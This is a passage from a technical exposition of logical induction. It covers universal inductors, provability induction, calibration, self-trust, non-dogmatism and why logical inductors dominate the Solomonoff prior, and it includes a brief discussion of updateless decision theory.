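T's losses are also limited, though this is less obvious. Strings that contradict a theorem are no longer plausible worlds for S, but they remain plausible for T because the universal inductor's deductive process is empty. Suppose S never loses more than L dollars in a world that is plausible at the time. Take a string that first conflicts with the prover's list on day m. It was plausible for S through day m − 1, so T had lost at most L dollars on it by then. The prover never withdraws a sentence, so ψ_n is false on this string from day m on, and all of T's later trades are worth zero there. T's loss on the string therefore never exceeds L dollars, so T exploits the universal inductor. This contradicts the definition,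 so S cannot exist.

The argument also requires the price of ψ_n to stay above some fixed positive number ε, since T's orders divide by that price. A strategy may divide only by numbers that are at least 1, but T can satisfy this rule by dividing both the numerator and the denominator by ε. It is not obvious that such an ε exists, because ψ_n keeps getting longer. If the inductor treated each new axiom as an independent event with probability ½, the price of their conjunction would fall towards zero.

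A theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call uniform non-dogmatism rules this out when the theory is consistent. If the limiting prices of the conjunctions ψ₁, ψ₂, ψ₃, … fell towards zero, a trader could buy a share of one conjunction for less than 50 cents, a share of another for less than 25 cents, and so on, and exploit the market just as the bets on 1111… exploited the fair-coin prices. The limiting prices therefore all stay above some positive number.

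The price of ψ_n on day n could still be lower than its limit. If it repeatedly fell far below the price ψ_n would reach later, another trader could buy the sentence and resell it at a profit. It can therefore be below ε on only finitely many days, and changing a market's prices on finitely many days never affects whether the market satisfies the criterion.

### What changes from the 2016 algorithm

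In LIA, the ratio used to calculate a conditional probability can exceed 1. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a market whose prices don't yet reflect how "and" works. On day 17, it prices "φ and ψ" at 12 cents but ψ at only 1 cent, so the probability of φ given ψ would be 1,200 percent. They define conditional probabilities to be at most 1, and their proof needs extra steps to stop T from buying when the ratio is too high. A universal inductor never has this problem, because every string that makes "φ and ψ" true also makes ψ true.

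The two constructions also differ on sentences that no trader has considered, where their probabilities are defaults that reflect no knowledge. LIA prices both the sentence and its negation at zero, while a universal inductor gives each value of an unmentioned bit probability ½, so the two probabilities add up to 1.

These improvements concern consistency within a day, and the example with two bits shows that a perfectly consistent distribution can still have arbitrary conditional probabilities. They also require a lot of computation, because the program has to find a probability for every string of length f(n), and there are more than a trillion strings of 40 bits.

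The more important difference is that a universal inductor has no built-in theory. A stricter version of the logical induction criterion would apply to methods that compute today's prices from the lists published so far, and would require a method to satisfy the criterion for *every* deductive process. LIA meets this universal version because it accepts any deductive process as input. Conditioning a universal inductor also gives a single method for all consistent theories whose lists are efficiently computable.

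There is a good argument that the universal version is the one that matters. Under weaker definitions of exploitation that allow a market to keep its prices constant, a market for one particular theory could offer its final prices from the first day. It would not need to learn, because its maker would have supplied the answers in advance.

A universal method can't do this. Imagine two theorem provers that publish the same lists for 100 days, after which one proves φ and the other refutes it. The method must give φ the same price on day 100 in both cases, so in at least one of them it has to change that price later. Sam Eisenstat did most of the work on a stronger, unpublished theorem that any method satisfying a certain weak criterion for every deductive process also satisfies the original criterion. The exact statement may need additional technical assumptions. If it holds, the choice between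 the two criteria matters much less than it seemed from the result about constant prices, because they differ only for methods designed for particular theories.

The post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* points out that a logical inductor can also supply inductors that withstand slower traders. For example, suppose we keep only the prices from days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, so that the nth price list in the new series comes from day 2^n. A trader that needs about 2^n steps to trade on that list takes time proportional to the original day number, so it counts as efficient in the original market and can't exploit those prices. The new series therefore resists traders that run in exponential time, but its nth price list takes much longer to compute than the original's.

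### Choosing a policy before learning the facts

Universal inductors were originally meant to help with a problem in decision theory. Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, an agent chooses in advance a policy for what to do after each possible observation, and keeps to it whatever it observes. The aim was to extend this to mathematical facts, so that an agent could choose its policy from a standpoint where it had not yet learned them.

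Suppose a reliable predictor makes an offer that depends on a distant digit of π. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If the digit is even, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 had the digit been odd. Before anyone computes the digit, a policy of paying has an expected value of

½ · $10,000 − ½ · $100 = $4,950,

while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the agent has learned that the digit is odd, however, paying simply costs $100. An agent that reconsiders at this point will refuse, and the predictor would therefore have paid it nothing if the digit had been even.

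To compare the policies, the agent needs the probabilities it had before it computed the digit. A universal inductor keeps these separate from the theorems learned later. The agent can choose its policy with an early distribution P_n and treat each theorem as a possible observation to condition on. LIA's early prices may also leave the digit uncertain, but they already depend on the theorems listed so far, and they don't form a distribution the agent could condition on other possible lists.

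The definition does not determine which day's distribution the agent should use. A very early distribution may be too crude to produce a sensible policy, while a late one may already give an odd digit a probability close to 1, conditional on the axioms of arithmetic, which removes the advantage of choosing early.

The agent also has to judge what would happen if it took an action that it will not take. This is difficult because the agent is a program, so its choice is a mathematical fact. If arithmetic refutes "the agent takes action a", a logical inductor over arithmetic gives that sentence a limiting probability of zero, so conditioning on it is undefined in the limit. The sentence may have a positive probability on any particular day, but nothing guarantees that probabilities conditioned on it make sense.

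An early proposal deals with this by giving the action to the traders. It describes a series of agents, each of which chooses one action without observing anything. For each action available to the current agent, the traders take that action as input and return trading strategies, which the algorithm turns into a separate probability distribution over bit strings. The agent uses these distributions to calculate each action's expected utility. It also recomputes what earlier agents did and how the traders bet each time. The traders gain or lose money based on their predictions for the actions those agents actually took.

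The scheme probably suffers from what decision theorists call spurious counterfactuals, which are false beliefs about an action that persist because the agent never takes it. Suppose each agent can choose either $5 or $10, and the richest traders predict that an agent who chooses the $10 will get nothing. The agent therefore chooses the $5. The traders are right about the $5 and lose no money for being wrong about the $10, so the next agent faces the same false prediction. This weakness was expected, and the scheme was offered only as a natural baseline.

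## What logical inductors learn about statements before they are proved

The logical induction criterion limits only the money that traders can make. Garrabrant and colleagues use it to prove a series of theorems about how sensible a market's prices are as probabilities. The theorems hold for every logical inductor, whether it comes from LIA or from conditioning a universal inductor on a list of theorems. The proofs, like the proof of convergence, describe traders that would exploit a market lacking the property being proved.

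### Provability induction

A program can easily be right about theorems eventually. It could give every sentence probability 0 and raise this to 1 once the deductive process proves the sentence. But until a theorem is proved, this program gives it the same probability as a sentence that can be disproved.

Consider a program prg that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although arithmetic can't prove this for all inputs at once. Let φ_n be the sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2". Each φ_n is provable, because a record of the program running on input n is a proof. But the runs get long very quickly as n grows. Suppose the deductive process proves φ₁ on day 1, φ₂ on day 10, φ₃ on day 100, and so on, so that it doesn't prove φ₂₀ until day 10^19.

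Provability induction is the theorem that if φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … is an efficiently computable sequence of provable sentences, then

P_n(φ_n) → 1 as n grows.

If the sentences are all refutable, P_n(φ_n) tends to 0 instead. "Efficiently computable" means only that the sentences are easy to write down, as they are here, however long they take to check. A logical inductor will therefore eventually give φ_n a probability near 1 by day n, and its lead over the deductive process will keep growing.

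To see why, suppose the market prices φ_n at 80 cents on day n, for every n. A trader buys one share of φ₂ on day 2 and waits until day 10, when the proof arrives and the share is worth $1. On day 11 it buys a share of φ₁₁, which pays off on day 10^10. On day 10^10 + 1 it buys a share of that day's sentence, which pays off on day 10^(10^10). The trader never has more than one share at risk and gains 20 cents each time, so its gains grow without limit and it exploits the market. It has made only 60 cents by the third payoff, but the criterion sets no limit on how long a trader can take. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a cleverer trader could exploit such a market faster.

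The trader has to check whether a share has paid off, but rerunning the deductive process may take too long for a polynomial-time program, so it reruns the process for only a limited number of steps each day. It may detect a proof long after the proof appears, which delays the next purchase but doesn't prevent it.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, and the source of the sentences to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often produced formulas without proofs. After Hardy has verified enough of these formulas, he begins to trust new ones before he can check them.

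The theorem also applies to questions about logic. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows, and let φ_n be the sentence "no proof of a contradiction from Peano arithmetic has f(n) or fewer symbols". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, each of these sentences is true, and a finite search can prove it, so the inductor's probability for φ_n on day n tends to 1. The unrestricted sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is independent of the theory, and its probability stays strictly between 0 and 1. A program that assumed every theory was consistent until someone found a contradiction would do equally well on the sentences φ_n, but it would continue to classify inconsistent theories as consistent for a long time. Given an efficiently computable list of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor's probability on day n that the nth theory is consistent tends to 0, even if the shortest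 proof of a contradiction is very long.

If a program never halts but arithmetic can't prove this, the inductor can't become certain that the program runs forever. It still learns to assign a probability near 0 to the claim that the program will halt within f(n) steps, for any computable f.

### What "in a timely manner" means

Garrabrant and colleagues say that a market assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃, … to the sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … in a timely manner if, for every ε > 0, there is a day N such that

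|P_n(φ_n) − p_n| < ε for all n > N.

The definition concerns the price of the nth sentence on day n, but this pace of one sentence a day is not very restrictive. If a sequence of theorems is efficiently computable, so are its even-numbered and odd-numbered subsequences. Applying provability induction to both shows that the inductor eventually learns at least two new sentences a day. The same argument works for the first n² sentences, or for any other polynomial number. A further theorem, persistence of knowledge, ensures that the prices stay accurate. If the limiting prices of the sentences follow an efficiently computable pattern, then the price of φ_n is close to the pattern on day n and every day after it, with an error that shrinks as n grows.

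"Timely" means that the inductor learns the pattern after a finite delay, whereas the deductive process takes longer and longer to reach each new instance. The definition places no limit on N, so the delay can be very long. The inductor could assign inaccurate probabilities to the first billion sentences about prg and still satisfy the theorem.

This also explains why the theorems concern sequences. Goldbach's conjecture is a single sentence, and a market that misprices it until someone settles it loses only a finite amount, which the criterion allows. Repeating the conjecture every day turns it into a sequence. If it is provable, provability induction implies that its price tends to $1, but for a repeated sentence this guarantees nothing about the price on any day before the proof.

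Putting a sentence in a more varied sequence helps only somewhat. For example, "prg(32) = 17" belongs to the sequences "prg(n) = 17" and "prg(32) = n", among many others. If the inductor has learned the patterns in these sequences by the time it reaches the sentence, the sentence's price will reflect them. But the sentence has a fixed place in each sequence, and nothing guarantees that the inductor will have learned the patterns by then. A mathematician therefore can't use these theorems to determine how much to believe a particular conjecture this year.

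### Preemptive learning

Provability induction requires the right answers to follow an efficiently computable pattern. Sometimes only the inductor's own later opinions follow one. For instance, each sentence in a sequence might sit at 10 percent for a long time before the deductive process settles it. The theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call preemptive learning covers this case. In symbols,

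lim inf P_n(φ_n) = lim inf (the highest price of φ_n on day n or later).

The lim inf of a sequence is the lowest level to which it keeps returning. If the price of every φ_n will at some point reach at least 30 cents, then for large n the price of φ_n must already be close to 30 cents or higher on day n. The same is true in reverse for prices that will fall.

The obvious trader buys φ_n when its price is low and resells it after the price has risen. It profits from the resale, so it doesn't have to wait for a proof. But it could still go deeply into debt. Suppose it spends $1 each day on shares that it can later sell for $2, but shares bought on day n can't be sold until day 4n. By day 100 it has spent $100 and sold only the purchases of the first 25 days, for $50, so it is $50 behind. By day 1,000 it is $500 behind. The trader does not exploit the market, because its possible losses have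 no limit even though every investment is profitable.

To solve this, the trader tracks its open investments and makes new ones smaller, so that together they never put more than $1 at risk. Once an investment makes a profit in every plausible world, it no longer counts towards the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues use this technique to prove that if an efficient method keeps finding investments that guarantee at least some fixed percentage return, the size of those investments must shrink to zero. Many of their other proofs use this lemma.

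### Learning how sentences are related

Provability induction doesn't determine the probabilities of the sentences "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2", since some are provable and others are refutable. However, exactly one of the three is true, and a good reasoner should use this fact before knowing which one it is. Coherence in the limit doesn't guarantee this, because a reasoner could give all three sentences probability 1 until the program finishes and then correct itself.

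Take any fixed number of efficiently computable sequences of sentences. If the theory proves for each n that exactly one of the nth sentences is true, then the sum of a logical inductor's prices for them on day n tends to $1. Suppose there are three sequences and the prices add up to only 90 cents. A trader can buy one share of each sentence and wait until every plausible world makes exactly one of them true. Its shares are then worth $1, so it gains 10 cents without predicting which sentence is true. If the prices add up to $1.10, it sells one share of each instead.

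This theorem is nontrivial even for a universal inductor, whose prices obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" every day. The fact that a program can't output both 0 and 1 on the same input comes from arithmetic, not from those rules, so the inductor has to learn this pattern if the theorem prover has not yet listed the relevant sentences.

The same reasoning applies to any linear relationship. Let A_n be a combination such as c + a₁φ₁ + … + a_kφ_k, whose coefficients may change from day to day, as long as an efficient formula gives them and their total size stays limited. Its value in a world comes from replacing each true sentence with 1 and each false one with 0. Its market value P_n(A_n) comes from replacing each sentence with its price. Affine coherence is the theorem that

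lim inf (the lowest value of A_n in any consistent world) ≤ lim inf P∞(A_n) ≤ lim inf P_n(A_n),

along with the reverse inequalities for the highest values. If A_n is worth at least b in every world consistent with the theory, then its market value on day n can fall short of b only by an amount that shrinks to zero.

For example, suppose that prg(n) outputs 0 whenever a second program, helper, reports an error on input n. Then "prg(n) = 0" is worth at least as much as "helper(n) reports an error" in every consistent world, so its price must be at least as high, up to a gap that shrinks to zero. Or suppose that exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, but it is hard to tell which three. The individual prices may rise and fall as the inductor discovers other facts, but the seven prices in each group will still add up to about $3.

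Affine coherence also improves on Ian Hacking's proposal to require Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) only after the reasoner has established that A implies B. If an efficient program can list pairs of sentences in which the first implies the second, the inductor's probabilities come to satisfy the nth pair's inequality by day n, even if the proof of that implication comes much later.

### Digits that look random

Affine coherence allows many different sets of prices. Ten sentences, each giving a different value for a distant digit of π, could cost 10 cents each, or one could cost 91 cents and the others a cent each. Both sets of prices add up to $1, but the second is unreasonable if nobody has any information about the digit. Matt Leifer's rule for betting on mathematics had this weakness, since it permitted a probability of 99 percent for no reason.

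Garrabrant and colleagues use the Ackermann function, Ack, a computable function that grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. In its usual version, Ack(n,n) is 3, 7 and 61 for n = 1, 2 and 3, while Ack(4,4) is far too large to write out in decimal. Let φ_n be the sentence "the Ack(n,n)th digit of π is a 7". This sentence is quick to write down because the position can be left as Ack(n,n). Computing the digit to check whether the sentence is true takes far longer than any polynomial-time program can run.

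Such digits aren't random, but they may look random to a reasoner with limited time. To make this precise, let t_i be 1 if φ_i is provable and 0 if it is refutable. A weighting gives each day i a number w_i from 0 to 1, and these numbers add up to infinity. If they are all 0 or 1, the weighting simply selects an infinite subsequence. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if

(w₁t₁ + … + w_nt_n) / (w₁ + … + w_n) → p

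for every weighting that an efficient program can express as a continuous function of the market's prices. In other words, no efficient method can select sentences that are true more or less often than the rest.

If a sequence of decidable sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p, then P_n(φ_n), the price of the nth sentence on day n, tends to p. So if no efficient method predicts the Ackermann digits of π, the price of "the Ack(n,n)th digit is a 7" on day n tends to 10 cents. Once the deductive process determines a digit, the price of the sentence about it moves to $1 or $0.

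Suppose instead that the market repeatedly prices these sentences at 6 cents. A trader buys them on those days, holding at most one open share in total at any time. About a tenth of its shares pay out $1 each, so after buying 1,000 shares it has spent $60 and received about $100.

The trader buys only when the price is low, so the sentences it buys are not a fair sample of the sequence. If the digit were a 7 only 6 percent of the time on those days, the low price would be correct. The proof rules this out by assuming that the sequence is pseudorandom. The amounts the trader buys each day are a weighting that depends on the market's prices, and the definition of pseudorandomness has to include such weightings to guarantee that a tenth of the sentences the trader selects are true.

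A sequence of theorems is pseudorandom with frequency 1, because every selection from it contains only true sentences, so provability induction is a special case of the theorem on pseudorandom sequences. That theorem also extends to frequencies that vary. Suppose the nth sentence is "the Ack(n,n)th digit is below 3" for even n and "the Ack(n,n)th digit is below 6" for odd n. If the digits are unpredictable, the prices will eventually alternate between about 30 and 60 cents.

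The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that no efficient method predicts the digits of π better than their overall frequency does. Under that assumption, the inductor's prices converge to that frequency.

### Calibration and correlated statements

A forecaster is well calibrated if, among the statements it gives a probability of 80 percent, about 80 percent turn out to be true. A logical inductor may not meet this standard on every sequence of statements, because even the best possible forecasts look badly calibrated on some sequences.

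Garrabrant and colleagues construct a sequence of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in the kth cluster states that the Ack(k,k)th digit of π is even. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give each sentence a probability of ½. Suppose the clusters turn out to alternate between true and false.

| Cluster | Sentences in it | Truth value | True sentences so far | Share true |
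|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | true | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 10 | false | 1 of 11 | 9% |
| 3 | 100 | true | 101 of 111 | 91% |
| 4 | 1,000 | false | 101 of 1,111 | 9% |
| 5 | 10,000 | true | 10,101 of 11,111 | 91% |

The reasoner assigned every sentence a probability of 50 percent, but the share of true sentences swings between 9 and 91 percent forever. It equals 50 percent only briefly, for example on days 20 and 202. Each new cluster is about nine times as large as all the earlier ones together, so a single unpredictable digit affects the share more than all the earlier sentences combined.

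The general theorem, called recurring unbiasedness, therefore guarantees only that the weighted average of P_i(φ_i) − t_i, which measures how far the prices have been too high, comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. If the average converges, it converges to 0. This holds for any efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences and any weighting of the kind defined above. The calibration result follows from choosing a weighting that selects the days when the price is near 80 cents. If the share of true sentences on those days converges, it converges to about 80 percent.

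Unbiasedness is more demanding than calibration because it applies to every efficient weighting. If only 70 percent of the statements a forecaster rates at 80 percent turn out to be true, it can improve its calibration by also assigning 80 percent to statements it knows are true. If an efficient method can pick out those added statements, a weighting that selects only them will reveal the bias.

A stronger result holds when the inductor gets timely feedback. Suppose a weighting selects sentences far enough apart that a polynomial-time program can determine whether each one is true before the inductor has to assign a probability to the next. The average bias on those sentences then converges to 0, even if the share of true sentences does not converge.

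The trader in the proof starts with $1 and stakes a small fixed fraction of its wealth on each selected sentence, much as a Kelly bettor does. When the next sentence arrives, it sells its old shares, whose price by then reflects the answer. It can therefore adjust its next stake to its gains or losses, and it can never lose more than its first dollar. This doesn't work without feedback. In the later clusters, no bet pays off until long after the cluster has ended, so the trader can't use early results to set its remaining stakes. If it bets on a million copies of the same claim, it wins or loses them all together.

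One can get feedback on the clusters by taking a sentence from one cluster and then skipping to a much later cluster, by which time someone could have computed the first digit. Garrabrant and colleagues use the same idea to weaken their definition of pseudorandomness. They consider only "patient" weightings, which place a limited total weight on the days between n and some later day f(n), and so can't count an entire cluster at full weight. If the Ackermann digits are unpredictable, half the selected sentences are true for every patient weighting, so the price of the nth cluster sentence on day n tends to 50 cents. Prices can therefore have a record that looks terrible on most days even if nobody could have improved them.

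### Beliefs about its own prices

A logical inductor is a program, so arithmetic can express claims about its prices. One such claim is "the price of φ_n on day n is above 70 cents". The inductor eventually learns to price this sentence near $1 on day n if the price of φ_n that day is clearly above 70 cents, and near $0 if it is clearly below. Garrabrant and colleagues call this introspection.

A trader can bet on such claims without computing the market's prices in advance, because its strategy is a formula that takes today's prices as inputs. If φ_n costs 75 cents and the claim about it costs only 60, the trader buys the claim and gains 40 cents when the deductive process confirms it. The word "clearly" is necessary because the strategy must be continuous, so the trader's order has to change gradually as the price of φ_n moves past 70 cents. Within a narrow range of prices, the trader therefore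 can't force the market to price the claim correctly. This range can shrink towards zero as n grows.

The exception matters most for self-referential sentences. Let χ_n be the sentence "this sentence's price on day n is below 80 cents". As with the 50-cent version, buyers profit at any lower price and sellers at any higher one, so the price tends to 80 cents, getting so close that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side it will fall on. By recurring unbiasedness, the share of these sentences that are true comes arbitrarily close to 80 percent infinitely often, so the price must be slightly below 80 cents much more often than not.

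Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a person whose friend owns a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that, at 10 o'clock tomorrow, "you will assign probability <80% to this claim". If the person becomes confident that the claim is true, it becomes false, and if they become confident that it is false, it becomes true. The only stable state is a belief so close to 80 percent that the person can't tell what the scanner will show.

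### Beliefs about its later prices

Bayesian reasoners believe today what they expect to believe tomorrow. Someone who is certain that tomorrow's evidence will convince them of a suspect's guilt should be convinced now. To state a similar result for logical inductors, Garrabrant and colleagues define an expected value for any quantity X between 0 and 1. On day n, it is the average of the prices of "X > 0", "X > 1/n", "X > 2/n" and so on up to "X > (n−1)/n". For example, prices of $1, 80 cents, 50 cents and 10 cents on day 4 give an expected value of 0.6.

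Let X be the price of φ_n on some later day f(n), such as day 2^n. The price of φ_n on day n and the inductor's day-n expectation of X get arbitrarily close as n grows. For example, an inductor can't keep pricing a sentence at 40 cents while expecting its price to rise to 60 cents.

A trader can profit from such a gap by buying a share of φ_n for 40 cents and selling 1/n of a share of each of the n sentences about X for a total of 60 cents. On day f(n), the trader sells φ_n at that day's price, q dollars. About a fraction q of the sentences about X are then true, so the trader owes about q dollars on them. The two amounts cancel to within a rounding error of 1/n, and the trader keeps the 20 cents.

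The inductor also trusts its later prices when it considers what they might be. Roughly, the self-trust theorem is

P_now(φ given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p,

up to a vanishing error, provided that the condition has more than a negligible probability. An inductor may give φ_n a probability of 30 percent today. But if it supposes that its probability on day f(n) will be above 95 percent, its conditional probability for φ_n is at least about 95 percent. It treats a future change of mind as a sign that it will have found a good reason.

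Unlimited trust of this kind would be a mistake. Let φ_n be the sentence "the price of φ_n on day f(n) is below 50 cents". If that price is exactly 50 cents, φ_n is false, so an inductor that supposes this should give φ_n a probability near 0 and disregard the later price. The exact theorem allows this because its condition is continuous. The condition changes gradually from false to true as the later price rises past p, so it never depends on the price being exactly some value. The inductor gives φ_n a very low probability on the supposition that its later price is exactly 50 cents, but a probability of about ½ if the supposition is only that the price is extremely close to 50 cents.

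## Limiting beliefs compared: why logical inductors dominate the Solomonoff prior

The prices of a logical inductor converge, so we can treat the limit P∞ as a set of beliefs and compare it with M, the weighted mixture of programs behind Solomonoff induction. P∞ satisfies the axioms of probability. For symbols that the theory never mentions, it gives every bit string at least a fixed fraction of the weight that M gives it.

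### A distribution over completions

A completion of a theory is a consistent set of sentences that includes the theory and contains, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation. For example, some completions of Peano arithmetic contain the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent", and others contain its negation.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P∞ is a probability distribution over the completions of the inductor's theory. P∞(φ) is the probability that the completion contains φ. They rely on a 1964 result of Haim Gaifman, by which three conditions are enough:

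- If the theory proves φ, then P∞(φ) = 1.
- If the theory refutes φ, then P∞(φ) = 0.
- If the theory refutes "φ and ψ", then P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ).

A trader can exploit any market that breaks one of these conditions. For example, if the theory refutes "φ and ψ" but the price of "φ or ψ" stays below the sum of the prices of φ and ψ, the trader can buy "φ or ψ" and sell both φ and ψ every day.

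In the limit, the reasoner is logically omniscient, and its remaining uncertainty is about independent sentences. Logical omniscience alone is easy to achieve. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) describes a method that goes through all sentences in order, accepting each one unless the sentences accepted so far refute it, in which case it accepts the negation. The accepted sentences form a single completion. A reasoner that gives them probability 1 and all other sentences probability 0 is coherent, and its beliefs are limit-computable. But it is certain about every independent sentence for no reason, and conditioning never changes its beliefs.

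Mercier and colleagues also prove that no coherent distribution over arithmetic can be easier to compute than P∞, which is limit-computable. If a program could approximate such a distribution's probabilities from below, it could construct a completion of arithmetic one sentence at a time. At each step it would wait until the approximation gave a positive probability to either the sentence or its negation, joined with the earlier choices, and then add that one. No program can compute a completion of arithmetic, so no program can approximate the probabilities from below.

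### Why the limit is never 0 or 1 without a proof

The statistician Dennis Lindley coined the name "Cromwell's rule" for the advice to assign probability 1 only to logical truths and probability 0 only to logical falsehoods. Conditioning can never move a probability away from 0 or 1, so a Bayesian who breaks the rule can't recover.

Logical inductors can break it on individual days. Changing the prices on finitely many days never affects the criterion, so we could set every price on day 23 to zero and still have a logical inductor. The market recovers because later prices don't come from conditioning on those of day 23. Non-dogmatism is a property of the limit:

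- If the theory does not refute φ, then P∞(φ) > 0.
- If the theory does not prove φ, then P∞(φ) < 1.

To prove the first part, suppose the price of φ falls towards zero although the theory never refutes φ. A trader with $1 spends 50 cents on φ when the price is below 50 cents, 25 cents when it is below 25 cents, 12.5 cents when it is below 12.5 cents, and so on. Each purchase buys at least one share, and together they cost at most $1. Some plausible world always makes φ true, and each share is worth $1 in that world. The trader's possible gains therefore have no limit, so it exploits the market. The second part follows by applying the same argument to "not φ". As usual, the exact proof uses orders that grow gradually as the price falls.

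### Infinite theories

Non-dogmatism covers one sentence at a time, but a theory such as Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms. Uniform non-dogmatism, which the conditioning of universal inductors relies on, extends the result. If a program can list the sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … and they are all consistent together with the inductor's theory, then there is some ε > 0 such that

P∞(φ_n) ≥ ε for every n.

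To apply this to a theory, let φ_n be the conjunction of its first n axioms. For example, suppose an inductor over pure logic has the symbol "∈" in its language but no axioms about it. If ZFC is consistent, the inductor assigns positive probability to "∈" satisfying every axiom of ZFC.

The trader who spends 50, 25 and 12.5 cents proves this too, if it buys whichever sentences on the list are cheap enough.

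### The Occam bound

How far from 0 must a sentence's limiting probability stay? Garrabrant and colleagues give a bound in terms of prefix complexity. They write κ(φ) for the length of the shortest program that outputs φ, in a programming language where no complete program is the beginning of another. For some constant C > 0 and every sentence φ that the theory does not refute,

P∞(φ) ≥ C·2^(−κ(φ)).

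Similarly, P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C·2^(−κ(φ)) if the theory does not prove φ. The constant C depends on the inductor and the programming language but not on the sentence. The lower bound on the probability of a sentence the theory does not disprove is therefore highest for sentences with short descriptions.

The proof uses a lemma about families of traders. Suppose an efficient program can generate traders 1, 2, 3 and so on, where trader k never risks more than $1 but could gain at least k dollars in some plausible world. We can combine them into one trader by taking half of trader 2, a quarter of trader 8, an eighth of trader 24, and in general 2^(−j) of trader j·2^j. The combination risks at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = $1. Trader 24's possible gain of $24 contributes $3, so the combination could gain at least $2 even if all the others lost everything. In general, it could gain at least j − 1 dollars for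 every j, so it exploits the market. Therefore, no such family can exist for a logical inductor.

To prove the Occam bound, let trader k buy up to k + 1 shares of every sentence φ that costs less than 2^(−κ(φ))/(k+1) dollars. It spends at most 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars on φ, and at most $1 over all sentences, because no program is the beginning of another. If the bound failed for every C, then for each k some unrefuted sentence would become so cheap that trader k bought all k + 1 shares of it. That sentence is true in some plausible world, so trader k could gain at least k dollars, which the lemma rules out. The trader can't compute κ(φ), but it can search for programs and use the length of the shortest one found so far. The resulting estimate of 2^(−κ(φ)) is never too high, so the trader never overspends.

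### Domination of the universal semimeasure

Now let b₁, b₂, b₃, … be basic sentences that the theory never mentions, so that it leaves all of them open. Each bit string then corresponds to a sentence. For example,

P∞(01101) = P∞(not b₁ and b₂ and b₃ and not b₄ and b₅).

For a universal inductor, which has no theory, these are simply the bits of its infinite string. The domination theorem states that there is a constant C > 0 such that

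P∞(σ) ≥ C·M(σ) for every finite string σ.

The Occam bound is too weak to give this result. For example, if σ is a string of n zeros, a program that prints σ and stops has to specify n, which for most n takes about log₂ n bits or more, so the bound shrinks at least about as fast as 1/n. But M(σ) also includes the short program that prints zeros forever, so it stays above a fixed positive number however large n is.

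The proof again uses a family of traders that each spend at most $1. Every day, trader k computes the latest estimate of M(σ) for each string σ in a growing list. It buys shares of σ when they cost less than 1/(2(k+1)) times that estimate. Because M is lower semicomputable, the estimates approach M(σ) from below, so the trader never overestimates M(σ).

Suppose that P∞ does not dominate M. Trader 9 buys strings that cost less than a twentieth of their weight under M.

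1. Imagine choosing the true string by running M's universal machine on coin tosses. A share of σ then has an average payout of M(σ) dollars, so every dollar the trader spends buys an average payout of at least $20.
2. Some string's limiting price is far below a twentieth of its weight, because no constant C works. The trader keeps buying such bargains until it has spent 50 cents or the average payout of its shares has reached $10. Spending 50 cents also brings the average to at least $10.
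3. An average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it. On at least one string, the trader's shares must therefore pay $10 or more, for a gain of at least $9.
4. The theory leaves every bit open, so this string always belongs to some plausible world.

The same reasoning gives trader k a possible gain of at least k dollars, which contradicts the lemma. In step 1, the machine may stop printing after finitely many bits, since M is only a semimeasure. The argument still holds, because extending a finite output can only increase the shares' payout.

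### Why M does not dominate P∞

The domination is strict because, for every constant C, some string σ has P∞(σ) > C·M(σ). Garrabrant and colleagues prove this using a set of sequences that has positive probability under P∞ and zero probability under M.

We number all programs and call a sequence of bits *separating* if its nth bit is 0 whenever the nth program halts with output 0, and 1 whenever the nth program halts with output 1. The other bits can be either. No program can compute a separating sequence. If one could, we could write another program that finds its own number n, computes the nth bit of the sequence, and outputs the opposite. But the nth bit of a separating sequence must match that program's output, which is a contradiction.

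A program can still list the requirements by running all programs in parallel and adding "b_n" when the nth program outputs 1, or "not b_n" when it outputs 0. The list is consistent, so by uniform non-dogmatism there is an ε > 0 such that every conjunction of these requirements has limiting probability at least ε. The set of separating sequences therefore has probability at least ε under P∞.

M gives separating sequences no weight, because the total weight of all n-bit strings that begin some separating sequence falls to zero as n grows. If the total instead fell toward 10 percent but never below it, we could choose a length at which it is at most 12 percent and store the finite list of such strings of that length. To find the nth bit of a separating sequence, a program could examine longer and longer extensions of these strings until its estimates of their weights added up to 8 percent,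 then take a majority vote on the nth bit, weighting each extension by its estimate. The winning side would have at least 4 percent. If the vote were wrong, every separating sequence would have to lie in the remaining 12 − 4 = 8 percent, but the strings that begin separating sequences always have a total weight of at least 10 percent. The program would therefore always give an allowed answer and so compute a separating sequence, which is impossible. The same argument rules out any other positive limit.

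Garrabrant and colleagues use completions of arithmetic to explain what this proof means, though the proof itself doesn't use them. If each bit records whether a sentence of arithmetic is in a completion, P∞ gives positive probability to the set of all completions of Peano arithmetic, while M gives it zero probability. The two examples are closely related because every completion contains a separating sequence, which we obtain by looking up the sentence "the nth program outputs 1" for each n.

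This also explains why we can't get a logical inductor by conditioning M on more axioms of arithmetic each day. M's weight for the conjunction of the axioms falls towards zero, so the conditional probabilities may behave badly.

### Predicting sequences with the limit

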